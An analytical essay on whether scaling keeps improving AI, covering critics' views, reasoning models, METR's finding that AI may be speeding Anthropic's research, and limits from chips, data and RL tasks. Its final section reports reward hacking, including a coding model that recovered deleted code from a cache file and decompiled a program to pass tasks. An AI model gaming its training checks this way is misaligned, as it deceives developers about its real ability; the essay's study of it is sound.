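Unhobbling may matter most for autonomy. Aschenbrenner cites METR's tests of agents built on GPT-4. The base model alone completed 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI first released completed 20%, and better post-training, tools and supporting software raised this to nearly 40%. All of these agents used the same pretrained model, so the improvement did not come from a larger one.

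Another of Aschenbrenner's examples supports the weak version more than the strong one. When researchers released the MATH benchmark in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of its problems, and its creators thought that much better results would probably need new algorithms. A year later, Google's Minerva solved 50%. Minerva was larger, but its developers also trained it further on mathematical text, had it write out its working and took the most common of many answers. Aschenbrenner also conceded that developers would run short of text and that progress would stall "without something new", so even his confident forecast depended on further research succeeding.

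### What the critics think is missing

In January 2023, before language models had become capable agents, researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Scaling laws for robotics & RL* that scaling was not the main problem in reinforcement learning. Games are closed worlds, so a better score in one may not lead to progress outside it. Gato needed experts to prepare its data for every environment, which left open how an agent would explore and collect good data by itself. Lambert also wanted researchers to show that an agent could generalise before they tried to scale it up.

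Language models have since partly solved all three problems. Pretraining gives an agent broad knowledge to generalise from, and it helps with exploration because the model's first attempts are sensible enough to succeed sometimes. Unit tests and simulated apps provide environments. Lambert's team named the resulting method "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in 2024. But Lambert was right that environments matter, since only more varied environments raised the maximum performance of Szot and colleagues' agents.

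Sutton, one of the best-known sceptics about language models, argued in a September 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Sutton also argued that they have no real goal by which to judge whether they did well. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its model of the world.

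The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. In his view, pretraining provides a starting point for learning from experience, much as fossil fuels gave people the means to develop other sources of energy. The NetHack results support Patel, since the best agent combined the two methods. Results in Go give Sutton some support. DeepMind's AlphaGo began with human games, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself, and it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Few other tasks, however, have both Go's easily generated practice games and its clear rules for who won.

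Patel's reply doesn't address learning on the job. An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed while it works, so what it learns about a project lasts only as long as its notes and context. *EdgeBench* found that models can improve for 12 hours under this restriction, but that doesn't show whether they could learn a job over a year.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to generating text one token at a time because small risks of error add up over a long answer. This argument uses the formula p^n again, and again leaves out recovery from mistakes. He also objects that text leaves out most of what animals learn by watching and acting. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company to build models that predict the important features of what will happen next, without every detail. If he is right, developers have been scaling the wrong kind of model. That would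 not mean scaling stops working, since the world models that researchers have tested also follow scaling laws.

Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he co-founded OpenAI and was one of the earliest believers in scale. In November 2025 he told Patel that an age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was returning. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do, because models still generalise far worse than people. The rapid growth in time horizons since then does not refute his view, because compute alone probably explains only a small part of that growth.

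The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in 2022 that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, like Moore's law about computer chips, and that lower prediction error is not the same as comprehension. Both points are sound, and studies of scaling have confirmed that loss can be a poor guide to ability. Marcus recommends combining neural networks with conventional programs that manipulate symbols, and in 2025 he said the leading models' use of code vindicated this approach. Aschenbrenner had already counted such tools as unhobbling, so Marcus disagrees with supporters of the weak version more about who predicted the approach than about whether it works.

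In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but "little will come of it". That improvement did lead to a significant result in May 2026, when OpenAI used a model to disprove Erdős's conjecture. But it was a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, so the proof does not show what a larger model could have done without that training.

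### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) are the best test of the argument so far. Their developers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to teach pretrained language models to reason at length before answering. The models became much better at mathematics and programming, and later agents depend on the same kind of training.

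The results for GPT-4.5 count against the strong version of the argument. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, then its largest chat model, in February 2025 without this kind of training. OpenAI reported that it solved 36.7% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.5 scored 38% and o3-mini 61%. Making the model larger clearly helped, but much less than changing how it was trained.

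Yet very little in the method was new. Researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades, and had known since 2022 that language models do better when they write out their working. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, in early 2024. In its first experiment, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a base model without any worked examples, and single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The team also tried two more complex methods, rewarding individual steps of reasoning and adding a search like AlphaZero's, but had little success with either, as Sutton's lesson would suggest.

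A few months before o1 was released, Aschenbrenner wrote that "a small amount of RL" might teach models to correct their errors, make plans and work on a problem for much longer. He was right about the method but underestimated the amount, since reinforcement learning has become a major use of compute.

François Chollet had long argued that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and that language models mostly retrieve patterns they have memorised. He designed his ARC puzzles to expose this, giving each one a rule the solver has not seen before. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more compute per puzzle. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough that nobody could have achieved by giving GPT-4 more compute.

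Both descriptions are reasonable. The ideas were known, so the weak version holds, but nobody knew which of them would work at scale until someone tried. No scaling law could have predicted the gap of more than two years between the first studies of written-out reasoning and o1. The next missing capability, such as learning on the job, could take a few months or many years, even if the right idea has already been published.

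Reinforcement learning may also have sped up progress temporarily. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 data, notes that horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. METR's latest estimate is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

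### AI that works on AI

If progress depends on ideas no one has had yet, AI systems might find them. A developer could then spend compute on running AI researchers, so scaling would lead to breakthroughs rather than make them unnecessary. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of whether this has begun.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth over roughly the previous year and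 a half.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

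Unreleased models contributed to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that results for the public models alone could be read as one sudden jump in an otherwise steady trend. Including the unreleased models makes that reading hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, but METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). Training compute is the input that scaling laws usually describe. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers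 saw "signs of life".

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to work out AI's share. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

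Anthropic's public account was also more cautious than its private one. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

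The evidence that remains public is weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that eight times the code would still make a researcher more than twice as productive, assuming each line is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with this conclusion.

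Anthropic's models may have started improving faster because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, not because AI was helping with research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out in November 2026 that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and agents were too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate, but each company has sped up only once.

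This would fit METR's lower figure for all developers, because their combined earlier progress already included OpenAI's acceleration. METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. METR's argument that AI now accounts for most of the speed-up relies on evidence that Anthropic removed, so outsiders cannot rule out the simpler explanation.

If AI is responsible, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Let g_c be the growth rate of training compute and g_a the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, so that overall progress is their sum. If compute keeps growing as before, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve m times as fast, where

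g_c + m × g_a = 2 × (g_c + g_a), so m = 2 + g_c/g_a

Under Aschenbrenner's assumption that the two grow equally fast, m is 3. Cotra allows for 2 to 3, because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain. Improving algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and experiments use compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of m², or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10 because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

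Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But people judge their own speed-up poorly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's systems complete internal tasks 80% of the time only up to a length of about 12 minutes, which suggests much less independence than a tenfold gain might imply. An assistant that handles many short tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time, though.

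Whether such gains lead to further gains depends on a loop with three stages, according to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). Better models do more research work, this work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks METR's results strengthen the first stage most. The results also count against economists who expect a shortage of compute for experiments to cancel out any gain in labour, since progress doubled without faster growth in compute. A shortage could still appear later, and the value of some algorithms may only become clear in larger training runs. Davidson concludes that the loop "could go either way".

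Future data could help distinguish between the two explanations of Anthropic's acceleration. If Anthropic sped up because reinforcement learning arrived late, its progress should settle at about twice its old speed, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If the acceleration comes mostly from AI helping to build new models, progress should speed up again as the models improve, unless new ideas become harder to find just as quickly. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so measuring the difference will require harder tests.

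## What could slow or stop the scaling?

Scaling could slow if developers run short of compute, data or practice for their models. By late 2026, none of these limits had visibly slowed the leading models. Chips are scarce, but training runs have kept growing. Good practice tasks and rewards that a model can't cheat may be harder to supply than chips. RL compute also can't keep growing tenfold every few months, because that pace was possible only while it was a small part of the budget.

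### Chips, money and power

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives these growth rates, updated in November:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models | 5 times |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times |

Higher spending and better chips together account for the first row, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. But training runs are growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. Developers can keep that up only by training for longer or taking a larger share of the world's chips.

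The largest developers still have some room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together used less than half. But OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's was growing threefold. At these rates, two companies that started with 20% of the total would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

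Beyond that point, a developer's compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Fourfold annual growth would then require total spending to multiply by about 2.7 each year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy. Otherwise, compute would grow more slowly, but it would still grow, because even a constant budget adds chips every year and each dollar buys more computing power than the year before.

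A lack of money could slow scaling, because some large companies' spending is growing faster than the cash from their operations. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June, the capital spending of five large technology companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations before the end of the year, so they would need savings or outside finance to keep expanding.

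Lenders have so far been willing to finance the expansion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, under a plan the company announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Broadcom and Google, which profit from the expansion, promised to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without such a promise, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That could change if revenue stopped growing, because the loans depend on future payments.

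Electricity has been less of an obstacle than many people expected. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the largest power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build and costs about $38 billion up front. If a single site became too large for its local grid, a developer could spread a training run over several. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

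Chips are the scarcest of the three. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record spending of nearly $700 billion a year was not buying enough compute to meet demand, and the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. The shortage affects who gets compute and at what price. Whether it has slowed the largest training runs is harder to tell, because developers have disclosed little about them since early 2025.

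### When RL becomes a large share of the budget

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model from its first RL experiment, for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, which it announced only a few months apart. The table, which sets pretraining at 100 units and multiplies RL compute by ten in each row, shows why no developer can repeat a tenfold increase many times.

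| RL compute | RL's share of the total | Growth of the total since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 | 4% | – |
| 37.5 | 27% | 1.3 times |
| 375 | 79% | 3.5 times |
| 3,750 | 97% | 8.1 times |

If RL starts with a share s of the budget, it can outgrow the budget by a factor of at most 1/s, which is about 28 in the first row. If RL grows tenfold every four months and the budget grows fivefold a year, RL will take up the whole budget in less than eight months. After that, RL can grow no faster than the budget, so its growth drops from a thousandfold to fivefold a year.

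RL's starting share is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, written in 2025, cites an estimate of about 20% for the finished DeepSeek-R1 model, based on operations instead of GPU-hours. At that share, the room to scale RL would last only about four months. Epoch AI expected RL to catch up with the largest training budgets within about a year if the tenfold steps continued.

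Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, which announces a programming model, says that the model's post-training used more compute than the pretraining of its base model. The leading developers don't publish how they divide compute between the two. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so post-training alone improved its models for 18 months.

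This arithmetic underlies the early-2026 forecast that growth in time horizons will slow back to a doubling every seven months by 2027. On that view, the faster growth since 2024 was a one-time gain from expanding something that had started small. At the slower rate, the 5.3 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 would have grown to about 17 hours a year later. The leading models instead reached about a working week, and METR's latest doubling time is about 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks, and the forecast still has a year to run.

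Epoch AI's index of general ability also shows no slowdown. It has risen at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

Progress may have depended less on the amount of RL than the forecast assumed. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt observed that large increases in RL compute had not produced very large jumps in ability. He had thought that models might manage eight-hour tasks by then, but GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. If the large increases brought only moderate gains, ending them should slow progress less than the forecast implies. Better algorithms and larger base models can also keep performance rising while RL's share of the budget stays constant. That share certainly has a limit, but the limit's effect on ability has not yet appeared.

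### Text, practice tasks and robot recordings

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text, and projects that language models will use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Potter, and training sets have doubled about every six months. A developer starting at 30 trillion tokens and keeping that pace would reach 300 trillion in 20 months. If data grow only as the square root of compute, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, it would take almost three years.

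Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the true stock is 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. At a doubling every six months, that range moves the date by less than a year in either direction. Text therefore doesn't limit the largest models yet, but it could before 2030. Developers can have models write more text, or put more of their compute into RL, where the model produces its own training data.

RL needs a different kind of data, consisting of environments, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and automatically graded tasks to do in them. Barber and Denain gathered prices by interviewing 18 people who build or use these environments and tasks.

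| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex programming task | $20,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four or five times as much. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, which would buy a million tasks at $1,000 each.

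The compute used to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. A badly made $200 task could therefore waste compute worth twelve times its price. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and a developer that runs its own chips may pay less per token. But the general conclusion is plausible, since attempts are getting longer.

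It is harder to buy good training tasks than to buy many of them. A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails, so buyers want it to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time. They may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, so tasks have to be replaced as the model improves. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that managing the experts who write tasks and checking their work was harder than finding them, and one founder said this was the only thing limiting the company's revenue.

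Developers can also have models make the tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes giving an agent a working program and its tests. The agent deletes one feature while keeping the rest of the program working. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and it earns reward by passing the original tests. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for the previous version because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. This method works well for software, which comes with tests. For office work and science, the supply of good tasks probably limits RL already.

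Robot recordings are scarcer still. Potter describes large centres where people do nothing but steer robots by remote control. As an invented example, suppose the operator and the robot together cost $40 an hour and a quarter of the recordings are usable. A usable hour would then cost $160 and a million usable hours $160 million, less than 2% of Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute. By a crude extrapolation from Xiaomi's experiments, 99% reliability would require 800 million hours, which would cost $128 billion. At such prices a company can afford to repeat the largest existing experiments but can't reach that reliability just by paying for more recordings, which is why robotics companies are turning to human video, simulation and RL.

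### Tasks that take weeks, or that nobody can check

RL improves a model in rounds, and long attempts slow every round. The 100,000-GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues took 7,400 updates. In their best arrangement, training could run at most eight updates ahead of the program that generates the answers. With that limit, if one attempt takes time T, 7,400 updates take at least 7,400 × T/8.

| Length of one attempt | Least time for 7,400 updates |
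|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6 days |
| 4 hours | 5 months |
| 1 week | 18 years |

More chips let a developer run more attempts in parallel, but they do not shorten each attempt. The last row is not a hard limit, because a developer could make fewer, larger updates. Agents also usually work faster than people, and many tasks that take a person a week might take an agent a few hours. The delay is unavoidable when the result depends on the outside world, such as a laboratory experiment or a customer's decision to renew a contract.

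A long attempt also teaches a model little for the compute it uses. Oxford Martin AIGI calculated that a pass or fail after a million tokens gives a model at most one bit of information. The result also doesn't show which of several hundred actions mattered. Cursor gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool that does not exist, gets an error message and carries on. This mistake hardly changes the final reward, so ordinary RL barely discourages it.

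Cursor addresses this by adding feedback at the point of the mistake. A program inserts a hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next action. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities even when the hint is absent. This lets the model learn more from each long attempt, but something still has to recognise the mistake.

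That is the harder problem when no program can check the work. A developer can ask another language model to grade the work against a list of criteria, or skip RL and train on examples of good work. Neither method has yet closed the gap between programming and judgement in METR's November tests, which Newsroom America summarises. Kinniment and colleagues add that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A developer can't reward an ability or fit a scaling law to it without measuring it, and this limit already applies to work that depends on judgement.

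### When training exploits the reward

Even an automatic check is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when RL pushes hard on an imperfect stand-in. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a large reward model, a network that scores answers, took their place and supplied the "true" score. The team trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then trained language models to please the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, but the true score rose, peaked and then fell. It followed

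R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in the true score and log is the natural logarithm. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the starting model, so it measures how far training has changed the model's behaviour. The constants α and β come from the fit.

The peak is where the slope, α − β log d − β, equals zero. This gives

d* = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of R(d*) = βd*

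Take α = 1 and β = 0.4 as an example. The peak is then at e^1.5, or about 4.5.

| Distance from the starting model | Gain in the true score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (the peak) | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 0 |
| 15 | −1.25 |

The whole gain is lost at a distance of e^(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times the distance at which the gain peaks. A developer who watched only the imitation's score would see it improve steadily in every row of the table.

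Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the gain there from 1.79 to 3.09. A better reward model therefore lets a developer train for longer before the true score falls. However, the law describes rewards from a learned model, and there is no reason to expect the same formula to hold for unit tests. To find the peak, a developer also needs an independent measure of quality, such as occasional human judgements.

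Unit tests are vulnerable to reward hacking. A model may look up the solution or find it in a later version of the code. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the criterion for a good environment. Builders need many rounds of correction to close these loopholes, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

Cursor saw more elaborate cheating as its model became more capable. In one of the tasks with a deleted feature, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover part of the deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to figure out for itself. Cursor caught both cases with monitoring agents. It doesn't report how often cheating occurred, so we can't tell from its account whether the rate rises with RL compute.

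For now, reward hacking makes RL more expensive but doesn't stop it, because developers can fix the tasks and monitor the model's attempts. Undetected hacking is a greater concern for forecasting. If a model learns to pass checks by cheating, its pass rate rises with compute and may fit a smooth curve, but that curve reflects both its cheating and its ability to do the tasks.
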